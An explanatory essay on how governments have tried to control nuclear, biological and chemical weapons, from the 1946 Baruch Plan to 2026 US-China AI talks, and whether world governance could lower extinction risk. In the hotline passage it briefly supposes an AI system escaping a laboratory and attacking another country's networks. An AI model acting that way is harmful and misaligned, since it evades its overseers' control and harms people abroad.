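The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has still not come into force. Governments' first attempt to control nuclear weapons was far more ambitious. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to give them up to an international agency that would run the dangerous parts of the world's nuclear industry. The plan combined a monopoly on scarce materials, international inspectors and force against violators, as some proposals for advanced AI do today.

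### An agency to own the atom

Scientists proposed international control of the atomic bomb before anyone had built one. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start talks on controlling it, but neither did. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union did so in five.

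After Hiroshima, Vannevar Bush proposed a plan in stages for the United States and the Soviet Union. They would first share basic science, then gradually open their mines and factories to inspectors. In the last stage, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State James Byrnes had favoured a harder line, but he accepted a version of Bush's plan after finding that the bomb gave him no leverage over Soviet diplomats. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

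The most detailed plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, came in March 1946 from a group of consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants thought inspection alone would fail, because a country with its own plants for making bomb material would always be close to a bomb. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still operate power stations under licence. Inspectors would not have to guess what a government intended, because any dangerous plant the authority did not run would be a violation.

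The consultants also planned for the agency's collapse. The agency would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would gain a large lead if governments seized the plants on their own soil.

The report had a serious technical flaw. It proposed that the agency supply power stations with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed nobody could use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that no such fuel is possible. If governments had adopted the plan, the agency might have spread bomb material around the world while certifying it as safe. The consultants also said little about punishing violations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they relied on openness and shared security, so the plan depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union.

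### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new commission, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. He began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He had kept the international agency but changed much of the rest. Five days later Andrei Gromyko answered with a Soviet plan.

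| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The agency owns them | The agency runs only the most dangerous plants, and private companies mine and refine | States keep them |
| First step | States set up the agency, and the United States begins handing over its bombs in stages | States, including the Soviet Union, reveal their resources | States ban atomic bombs and destroy them within three months |
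| Punishment | Not settled | Swift and certain, possibly by atomic attack | Each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not settled | No veto on atomic matters | The veto remains |

The two governments disagreed most about who should take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have shown outsiders where its uranium and factories were while the United States still had its bombs. An enemy could have used that information to choose targets. The United States could also have withdrawn early having given up very little, which Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a hidden American veto. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building its own. The Soviet Union could likewise have withdrawn with a gain.

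Baruch put most of his effort into fighting the veto, although the veto probably mattered little. If a great power broke the agreement, a Security Council vote would not stop it, and the other powers would have to threaten war with or without the Council's permission. The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence keeps a veto for the United States and China.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. Talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, and by 1959 the two countries together had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

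### Could the plan have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. In the first months of 1946, a Soviet spy ring came to light, Soviet troops missed a deadline for leaving Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. By the middle of the year, American leaders no longer expected agreement and kept negotiating mainly for propaganda. Soviet leaders also wanted propaganda, and hoped to learn about the American programme. Neither country slowed its work on bombs during the talks.

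Historians disagree about how much Baruch was to blame. Gregg Herken describes mixed motives, including Baruch's wish not to be a mere "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. Shane Maddock suggests that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda from the start. *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study from the 1970s, treats it as "an early, serious attempt" at control. Barton Bernstein argues that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other demanded, and David Holloway stresses how determined Stalin was to have his own bomb. If Bernstein and Holloway are right, the consultants' milder version would have failed too, though it might have had a chance if Baruch's terms were the main obstacle.

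Historians know far more about American decisions than Soviet ones. This is also a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing conclusions mainly from how it ended. They find the process more informative. A proposal that would have sounded absurd in 1944 was official American policy two years later. People had just lived through a terrible war, they were building new international institutions anyway, and they had seen what the bomb did to two cities. The scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for control. A government that wants to limit superintelligence might have no disaster like Hiroshima to cite, and the AI industry is private and spread across many countries.

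That support did not last. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, a 2026 essay, concludes that the best people can negotiate in the best faith and still fail. The 1946 talks are poor evidence for this, since both governments had largely stopped negotiating in good faith by the time they exchanged plans. They are better evidence that the time to negotiate can be very short, since relations had already soured when Baruch gave his speech, only ten months after Hiroshima.

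### What governments settled for

The United Nations dissolved its atomic commission in 1952. Five years later, governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants but does not take ownership of them. Later treaties also required less of states.

| Treaty | Members | Inspection | Known or alleged violations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | 191 | International inspectors check nuclear material in countries without the bomb | Secret work in Iraq, Libya and North Korea | Nine nuclear-armed states |
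| Biological Weapons Convention, since 1975 | Nearly 190 | None | A vast Soviet programme | No country admits having such weapons, but nobody can check |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, since 1997 | 193 | International inspectors visit declared sites | Attacks in Syria, and poisonings that Western governments blame on Russia | Members have destroyed all the stocks they declared |
| New START, 2011 to 2026 | United States and Russia | Up to 18 visits a year by each side, until 2020 | Russia refused inspections and then suspended its participation | At most 1,550 deployed warheads each, until the treaty expired |

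Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five countries that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any, and in return received help with nuclear power. In 1963, when only four countries had the bomb, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have it by the 1970s. Nine have it now, which makes 36 pairs of countries that could fight a nuclear war, compared with 300 if 25 had it. Many of those pairs would be friendly, but every additional arsenal brings more chances for accidents and theft.

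The treaty is not the only reason so few states have nuclear weapons. Governments that had already decided against the bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign. The United States protected allies such as Japan and West Germany, so they had less need of their own weapons, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work on theirs. Before 1991, inspectors mostly looked at sites that members had declared, and they missed a secret programme that Iraq built elsewhere. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, but other states did not rush to copy it. The treaty survived because North Korea's neighbours were still safer with nine nuclear states than with many more.

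A single violator matters much more when the weapon is a germ that spreads. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty banning them, partly because it doubted their military value and already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed bad meat. The Soviet government never admitted the truth, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who defected that year, said that it had stockpiled tonnes of smallpox virus after health workers had spent years eradicating the disease. He also recalled that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too, and there were no inspectors who could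 show them otherwise.

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey written in 2019, compares the institutions behind the two treaties. The organization that polices the chemical ban had about 500 staff and a budget of around €70 million a year, while the biological ban had a support unit of three people. Countries tried to negotiate an inspection system for the biological ban but failed in the early 2000s.

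Chemical inspectors have a better record. They confirmed the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of its stock in 2023. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and gave up most of its stock, but investigators later found that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. If the goal is to prevent extinction, governments have focused on the wrong weapons. Nerve gas can kill thousands of people but could hardly kill everyone. An engineered germ might, but the treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors.

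### Limits between Washington and Moscow

The two countries with the largest arsenals have also agreed to limit their weapons. Their first agreements, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers. Each side then began fitting missiles with several warheads each, and the arsenals kept growing. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, acknowledges in *Cold War to Code War* that these talks did little to cut arsenals but argues that they prepared the way for treaties that did. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today.

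Most of that fall came as the Cold War ended, when both governments wanted fewer weapons for their own reasons. Treaties still helped by letting each side watch the other dismantle its missiles. The reductions made a nuclear war somewhat less destructive, but one is still possible, and 12,000 warheads could kill hundreds of millions of people. Smoke from burning cities might also ruin harvests around the world.

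New START was the last of these treaties. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in decades.

Donald Trump wanted China to join a new arms-control agreement. China has consistently refused on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). When Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they announced no arms-control talks. "It's not an easy thing to do – give them up," Trump said of nuclear weapons at the start of the meeting.

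### Dangers without a treaty

Rhodes and Kemp mapped how well international law covered each danger that could kill at least a tenth of humanity. They found treaties on nuclear weapons and climate change, but most lacked strong enforcement. Nobody was responsible for watching for new dangers or coordinating the response to them. International law barely covered cyberwarfare or cooling the planet with particles in the atmosphere, which one overconfident country might try alone.

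Asteroids were among the better-covered dangers. Space agencies shared their observations and planned together how to deflect one, with few formal rules. This fits governments' incentives, since none gains an advantage by letting an asteroid hit Earth. There was little law where governments did see an advantage. The survey described the development of AI that could match humans as "ungoverned" and cited a count of 45 projects in 2017, only 15 of which did any safety research.

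Rhodes and Kemp also doubted that talks on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a person's decision, would succeed in the foreseeable future, because the great powers showed little interest. Countries had discussed these weapons for more than a decade under a convention that restricts landmines and other conventional weapons. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus.

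Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel objected. After arguing through the night over a few words, countries reached a compromise on 21 November. They will work out the elements of a possible agreement by 2028, but have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

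The chair called this a significant achievement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes a campaigner who saw it as two more years of delay. Both descriptions are fair. Drafting is a step beyond discussion, but any one country can still block the result, and armies will keep developing the weapons meanwhile. Autonomous drones are unlikely to cause extinction by themselves, but the talks are a useful test because they concern a limited use of AI that most governments already want to restrict, and the leading military powers still refused to be bound.

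Some observers suggest leaving the convention and negotiating elsewhere. A majority could then write a strict treaty without Russia's consent, but the treaty would not apply to Russia.

### The United States and China talk about AI

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, began their own talks in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Both governments announced the agreement, in a White House fact sheet and in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The next round of talks was due in November.

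Some commentators compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after diplomats had needed hours to pass messages during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline for AI could help if, for example, a system escaped from a laboratory and attacked another country's networks, because the government responsible could explain that it had not ordered the attack. However, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. A government might also keep quiet about an accident that exposed its weakness.

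In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

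Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their governments described the results differently:

| Subject | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Bessent said that both presidents had agreed to keep humans involved | The official account of the meeting includes no such agreement |
| AI safety | Trump said that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good | Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks, and for AI to stay under human control |
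| International rules | Trump opposed global regulation of AI | Xi urged the two countries to coordinate |
| Competition | Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead | Xi asked for more communication on trade |

The promise about military AI is the most concrete item, but it rests on what Bessent told a television interviewer the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and at another that the rule applied to "major" operations. The second version is weaker, because it would keep a computer from starting a war but would allow a drone to choose its own targets once the war had begun. It would also be consistent with the American position in Geneva, where diplomats were resisting binding limits the same week.

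Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports only Xi's general appeal about AI and omits the round of the AI dialogue due that month. Trump told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His endorsement of guardrails is compatible with his rejection of global regulation if each country is to build its own guardrails, but that approach would not affect the race between them.

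The same day, both presidents agreed to a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin. The full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), is four short paragraphs long. The three countries promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date or target and do not mention AI. They repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, traces to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Two years later, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, so a vague statement can lead to a concrete agreement. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the new declaration.

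In another paragraph, the three presidents call state consent a principle "of paramount importance" and warn international courts not to abuse their powers over officials. Any attempt to bind great powers without their agreement would have to overcome the stated position of all three.

By early December 2026, the United States and China had made some general statements and agreed on a communication line, one of the early steps in the draft agreement on superintelligence. Neither had promised to tell the other about its training runs or to limit them. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) expected modest steps like these, because both countries fear a catastrophe but also see AI as central to their rivalry. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

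### Has partial control bought time?

An optimist can point to many partial successes. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have not done so, and chemical arsenals are mostly gone. The 2026 essay on the Baruch Plan suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be much more achievable than one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology. None of these measures removed the danger, but even a modest reduction in yearly risk makes a difference over decades. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the world would have a 45% chance of avoiding one for 80 years. Halving the yearly risk would raise that to 67%.

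Delay also helps if people use the time, as they did when they developed the better satellites that made the 1972 missile limits practical. With AI, however, delay can make inspection harder because algorithms keep improving.

A pessimist will reply that no great power has ever given up a weapon it considered decisive. The five nuclear powers that promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate towards disarmament still have nuclear weapons, more than half a century after the treaty took effect. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned Soviet weapons to Russia, but none of the four was a great power. The United States gave up its biological weapons, but it already had nuclear weapons, which were more reliable.

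The pessimist's case is stronger for superintelligence than for nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that once a country can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security. The superpowers therefore gave up fairly little when they accepted limits in 1972 and later cut their arsenals. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. A government that stopped short of superintelligence would be giving up something more like its first bomb than its ten-thousandth, and countries failed to agree to give up the first bomb in 1946.

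### How much was luck?

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 may owe as much to individuals as to treaties. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

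These stories do not show how close war was. Petrov's superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him, and a torpedo fired at a ship might not have led to an exchange of missiles. Historians can count such incidents, but they can only guess how likely each one was to start a nuclear war. If ten incidents each had a 5% chance, the chance that at least one would start a war was about 40%. If each had a 0.5% chance, it was only about 5%.

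Humanity's survival so far is nearly worthless as evidence that governance can prevent extinction, because people can only look back on a history that somebody survived. Imagine a thousand planets like Earth, half facing a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction and half a 2% risk. After 80 years, about 460 of the safer planets and 100 of the more dangerous ones would still have inhabitants, and historians on all 560 would find a perfect record of avoiding extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom have called this effect an "anthropic shadow". Philosophers dispute how far it extends. Some would say that being alive makes it more likely that one's planet is among the safer ones, as these numbers suggest, but the perfect record adds no further evidence.

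The bias is much weaker for disasters that leave survivors. A nuclear war would probably leave many, and they would certainly remember it. The chance of going eighty years without one is 92% if the yearly risk is 0.1% and 20% if it is 2%, so the absence of nuclear war favours the lower figure by about 4.6 to 1. Even if one nuclear war in ten killed everybody, the ratio for people looking back from a surviving world would still be 4.3 to 1. Eight decades without nuclear war are therefore real evidence that the risk was not extremely high.

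The 80 years without nuclear war are weak evidence that the yearly risk was low enough to avoid one over the long term. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, there would be a 67% chance of going 80 years without a nuclear war, but a more than 99% chance of having one within a thousand years. There is no comparable record for engineered pandemics or superintelligence, and a first failure might leave nobody to correct the estimate of the risk.

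## Would a world system of governance come in time, and would it lower the risk enough?

Governments have so far only partly restrained dangerous technologies, and the remaining yearly risk could still make a catastrophe likely within a thousand years. Many writers on extinction nevertheless hold the "time of perils" hypothesis, named after Sagan's phrase. They think the risk of extinction is unusually high now and will stay high for a few centuries, but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives that period. Jebari and Adler observe that few of these writers explain why the risk should fall. To explain the fall, they argue that several leading theories of international relations predict a world system of governance, and that such a system would remove much of the danger.

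World governance would lower the risk partly by making war between great powers less likely. Jebari and Adler think that only great powers have enough weapons to threaten the species, and that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, with their present arsenals, would probably not cause a nuclear winter severe enough for extinction. Rivalry is also dangerous in peacetime, because governments that fear falling behind take risks with their own weapons. The Soviet Union, for example, built the capacity to produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox. States that distrust each other also cooperate badly in emergencies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments hoarded tests and protective equipment, and some spread false stories about foreign vaccines, behaviour that could be fatal in a worse pandemic.

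Jebari and Adler don't estimate how much a world system of governance would lower the risk of extinction, which they consider difficult to predict. Their case therefore depends on whether the system would come soon enough, lower the risk enough and last.

### Trade, institutions and democracy

Liberal theorists of international relations expect the world to integrate gradually. Trade makes war more expensive for both sides, and traders want common rules and someone to settle their disputes. In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed pooling French and German coal and steel to make war between the two countries "materially impossible", and that arrangement grew into the European Union. The political scientist Robert Keohane argued that international institutions are harder to create than to maintain, so states go on using them even after the power that founded them declines.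 Democracies rarely fight one another, so if democracy spread everywhere, governments could disarm. Liberal theorists expect each of these processes to strengthen the others, until the world resembles a larger European Union.

The liberal prediction of peace is weaker than it first appears, because it depends on trade deepening, institutions surviving and democracy spreading, none of which is certain. Keohane's theory explains how states can cooperate under anarchy, but it doesn't predict that anarchy will end.

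Jebari and Adler also draw on realists such as Burnham and Deudney. But Burnham expected either a world empire or the destruction of civilization, and Deudney describes an arrangement that would make states safer, though he is not confident that they will adopt it. Only one of the theorists they discuss argues at length that a world state must come.

### Wendt's inevitable world state

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, starts from the idea that people want recognition as well as safety. Recognizing someone means accepting that they have rights and are owed reasons for how they are treated. People will risk their lives for recognition, as soldiers and revolutionaries do. Wendt adopts the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's argument that unequal recognition cannot last. A slave resents the master and will rebel when possible, while the master gets little satisfaction from the respect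 of someone he considers worthless. Nations want recognition too, but a world of sovereign states denies it to them because each state keeps the right to decide that foreigners may be killed.

Fear of nuclear weapons would not be enough to unite the world, in Wendt's view. Nuclear states can deter one another, so they may prefer a standoff to giving up their sovereignty. Even if all of them would be safer under a common authority, none can trust the others enough to submit first. He therefore thinks that people must come to see themselves as members of one community. Competition for better weapons pushes them in that direction by making war steadily less tolerable, and he expects this to happen through five stages:

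| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing, since every other state is an enemy | Conquered peoples rebel, and equal rivals wear each other out |
| Society of states | Each other's right to exist, but not an end to limited wars | Wars become costlier, and people do not want to die in them |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | No state has to help another that is attacked |
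| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Any state can leave and rearm |
| World state | A common authority that can enforce the rules | Wendt sees no internal reason for it to fail |

The world could skip stages or slip back, but Wendt thinks it would always move forward again. He thinks that even if Germany and Japan had won the Second World War, the peoples they conquered would eventually have broken away or gained equal rights. The final world state would not need a single leader or army. National forces could carry out its decisions, and Wendt thinks a completed European Union, extended to the whole planet, would qualify.

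He considers the great powers the largest obstacle, because they can treat weaker states as they please. He expects them to agree to share their sovereignty as destructive weapons spread to small states and groups, and names North Korea and al-Qaeda as early signs. North Korea has since acquired nuclear weapons, but the great powers have responded with sanctions, missile defences and deterrence instead.

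As evidence of a long-term trend, Wendt cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's finding that the number of independent political communities has fallen greatly over 3,000 years, despite a rise in the twentieth century when colonies became independent. But much of that fall came from conquest, so the trend is a poor guide to what nuclear-armed states will do.

In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon and Wendt (2005) debated whether Wendt's theory that a world state is inevitable leaves enough room for human choice. Vaughn Shannon argued that a world state is not inevitable. Wendt (2015) still maintained in a lecture that it is.

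Even if Wendt is right, his theory can't show that a world state would come in time. He compares the world's development to that of an embryo, which becomes an adult unless disease or death interrupts it, and he concedes that an asteroid, a plague or an ecological collapse could prevent a world state. So he is claiming that a world state is inevitable only if nothing destroys humanity first. He guesses that the process will take "100–200(?) years", but says that nothing in his argument depends on the number. The process is also dangerous, because it relies on weapons becoming more destructive until states can no longer bear the danger. Wendt suggests that the memory of a regional nuclear war might help to unite people, but an engineered germ or a superintelligence might leave no survivors.

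### Power, oceans and nationalism

The political scientist John Mearsheimer expects anarchy to continue. He argues that states can never be sure of one another's intentions, so each is safest when it is as powerful as possible. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), he argues that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power among states and matter "only on the margins". In his view, great powers set them up to serve their own interests and ignore them when those interests change. If he is right, adding more institutions will not gradually produce a world system of governance.

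Keohane and Martin (1995) asked in reply why major states spend so much on institutions if institutions do not matter. Mearsheimer answered that American policymakers dislike realism and prefer the rival theory. That might explain American behaviour, but it explains less convincingly why so many other governments also spend money and effort on institutions. *The Outsiders*, an essay on China and Russia, takes a position between the two. It finds that joining international institutions has not restrained countries that want to change the world order, and has even helped them win allies and gain influence over trading partners. But it also finds that membership can affect the methods they choose. Such institutions could make rivalry less violent without ending it.

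Mearsheimer thinks that if states will not unite voluntarily, it is also impossible for one of them to conquer the rest. A state can dominate its own region, as the United States dominates the Western Hemisphere, but in *Can China Rise Peacefully?* he argues that no state can subdue distant great powers, because sending and supplying armies across the Atlantic or the Pacific is so difficult. Nationalism also makes even a weak country very hard to occupy.

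Jebari and Adler reply that oceans matter less than they did in the days of the British Empire, because nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberattacks can reach across them. This answers the point about distance well, but they do not address nationalism. The United States reached Afghanistan and Iraq easily but could not govern either as it wished. Advanced AI might change this by letting a conqueror watch and police a hostile population cheaply, but the result would be very different from the peaceful union that liberals expect.

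### What has happened since 2022

Jebari and Adler extend two trends to argue that a world system would arrive within centuries rather than millennia. World trade rose from about 25% of global output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022. Over the same period, governments created many new norms and institutions, from the Helsinki Accords in 1975 to the International Criminal Court in 2002.

Most of the growth in trade happened before the financial crisis. According to the World Bank, trade had already reached about 60% of world GDP in 2008, and it fell back below that level in 2023. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though it sold large amounts of gas to Europe and risked losing its best customers. Global military spending, which should fall as trust grows, rose from $2.4 trillion in 2023 to $2.7 trillion in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The V-Dem Institute,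 which rates political systems, counted more autocracies than democracies in 2024 for the first time in about two decades.

Institutions have had a more mixed record. Countries adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, and a treaty to protect life in the high seas came into force in January 2026. That month the United States left the World Health Organization. None of the three strongest military powers belongs to the International Criminal Court, and in 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on several of the court's judges.

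Mearsheimer wrote in *War and International Politics* (2025) that security competition among China, Russia and the United States was back "with a vengeance". According to India's World's summary of his article *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), he expects the same three countries to remain the great powers over the next fifty years. He also thinks institutions that include all three are becoming harder to run, while China and the United States build rival orders.

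Four years of recent reversals weaken an argument that relies on extrapolating a trend, but they do not refute a theory about the next two centuries. A liberal writing in 1942 would have had far more reason to despair. The trend also doesn't obviously lead to a world system of governance. Trade could reach 100% of world output without creating any authority over nuclear weapons, and European countries traded heavily with one another before they went to war in 1914. Trade and treaties may well continue to grow for centuries while the great powers keep control of the few things that could cause extinction.

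### The arithmetic of survival

If the risk of catastrophe is the same in every century, the average time until it happens is 100 years divided by the risk. If the risk stayed at Ord's estimate for this century, one in six, the average would be 600 years, although Ord expects the risk to fall.

| Risk per century | Average time until catastrophe | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
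|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 600 years | 16% | About 1 in 80 million |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 years | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million years | 99.9% | 99% |

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. For the species to expect another 300,000, people would need to lower the risk of extinction to about one in 3,000 per century.

How soon the risk falls also matters. If it stays at one in six per century until a world system appears, humanity has a 69% chance of surviving a wait of two centuries but only a 16% chance of surviving ten. If the system then permanently lowers the risk to one in 1,000 per century, the average time from today until catastrophe is about 70,000 years with the shorter wait and 17,000 with the longer one. If Mearsheimer is right only about the next fifty years, the chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 9%.

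A temporary fall in risk would achieve much less than a lasting one. If governance removed all risk for the next five centuries but then collapsed, and the risk returned to one in six, it would add only 500 years to humanity's average survival time. That delay would still benefit a great many people.

### Thorstad's challenge

The philosopher David Thorstad uses the same arithmetic in *High risk, low reward* (2023) to question how valuable it is to reduce extinction risk. Greater danger may not make prevention more important, even though it seems natural that it would. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, for ever. Humanity would then survive four more full centuries on average. Removing all the risk from the present century would raise that to five, a gain of only one century, because the risk in every later century would stay the same.

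Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to do a great deal to survive. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left. Similarly, it is enormously valuable to prevent extinction now only if the time of perils is short and the risk afterwards is very low.

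In one of Thorstad's examples, the risk of extinction is 20% per century, and people cut it by a tenth for this century only. If the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1% per century, their work is worth 16 extra centuries of human life. If the danger lasts ten centuries, it is worth 2.8, and if it lasts fifty, only 0.1. Thorstad disputes the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more valuable than, for example, reducing poverty, but he doesn't deny that it may be worthwhile for the sake of people now living.

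Thorstad then looks for reasons to expect a large fall in risk. One is Ord's hope that humanity will become wiser and more united. Thorstad answers that many nations already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a government responsible for everyone would have at most about twenty times as much reason to care about extinction as they do. By the same reasoning, the ratio would be about 24 for the United States, which has 4.2% of the world's people, and about 6 for China, which has 17%. Thorstad considers a twentyfold change far too small. A united humanity might not be much more patient either, because voters could reject a government that gave the distant future much more weight than they did.

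Another possible reason is economic. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, people care less about extra consumption as they get richer and more about living to enjoy what they have, so they move more workers and research into safety. Risk is proportional to *C*<sup>ε</sup>/*H*<sup>β</sup>, where *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. If ε and β are both 1, a society that doubles its consumption and quadruples its safety output halves its risk. With the right choices, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero.

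Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but doubts it for several reasons. New technology drives most of the danger, and assigning more workers to safety can't always remove it. Some safety technology, such as systems for deflecting asteroids, can itself be dangerous. The model also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, while real countries leave much of that work to one another. World governance could help with that last problem, but it would not guarantee that safety research succeeds.

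### Does unity change more than how much leaders care?

Jebari and Adler reply that Thorstad misidentifies the main benefit of unification. They argue that a world government would reduce the risk mainly by changing its members' situation, even if nobody became more concerned about extinction. States under anarchy arm because they fear each other, and a world government would remove that reason.

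The earlier example of two states racing to build superintelligence supports them. When each racer added a 1% chance of disaster, both states raced and gained 2.9 each, although they would have gained 6 each by holding back. A single authority responsible for both would compare a total of 12 from holding back with 5.8 from racing, and stop the race. It could do so without caring twenty times as much about disaster or being wiser than the two governments it replaced. Thorstad's ratio measures how much more a world government would gain from safety, but a small change in incentives can completely change what leaders do.

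This shows only that unification could reduce the risk by more than a factor of twenty. The actual reduction depends on how much of the risk comes from competition between states. If competition caused 90% of a one-in-six risk, and a world system eliminated that part, a risk of one in 60 would remain, and the average time until catastrophe would be 6,000 years. To bring the risk down to one in 1,000, the system would have to remove more than 99% of the original risk.

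Competition probably explains much of the danger from an AI race or a nuclear war, but less of the danger from lone attackers and accidents. Even without rushing, a united world could still build a superintelligence that it failed to control. Peace between its members would therefore not be enough to make the risk of extinction very low.

Jebari and Adler accept part of this. They expect their system to give humanity time to reduce risk in other ways, and they think their argument makes it more likely that people will survive the centuries and perhaps millennia after the time of perils. They do not claim to have shown that civilization could last a billion years.

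### Would it last?

Wendt argues that a world state would be stable mainly because it could stop members from leaving, which no looser arrangement can do, and because it would satisfy the demand for recognition that brings down empires. He doesn't think nationalism would break it up, because nations that have won recognition can join freely and keep their identities. Another worry is that states have always defined themselves against foreigners, and a world state would have none. Wendt suggests that people could define it against their own violent past, as modern Germany defines itself against the Nazi state.

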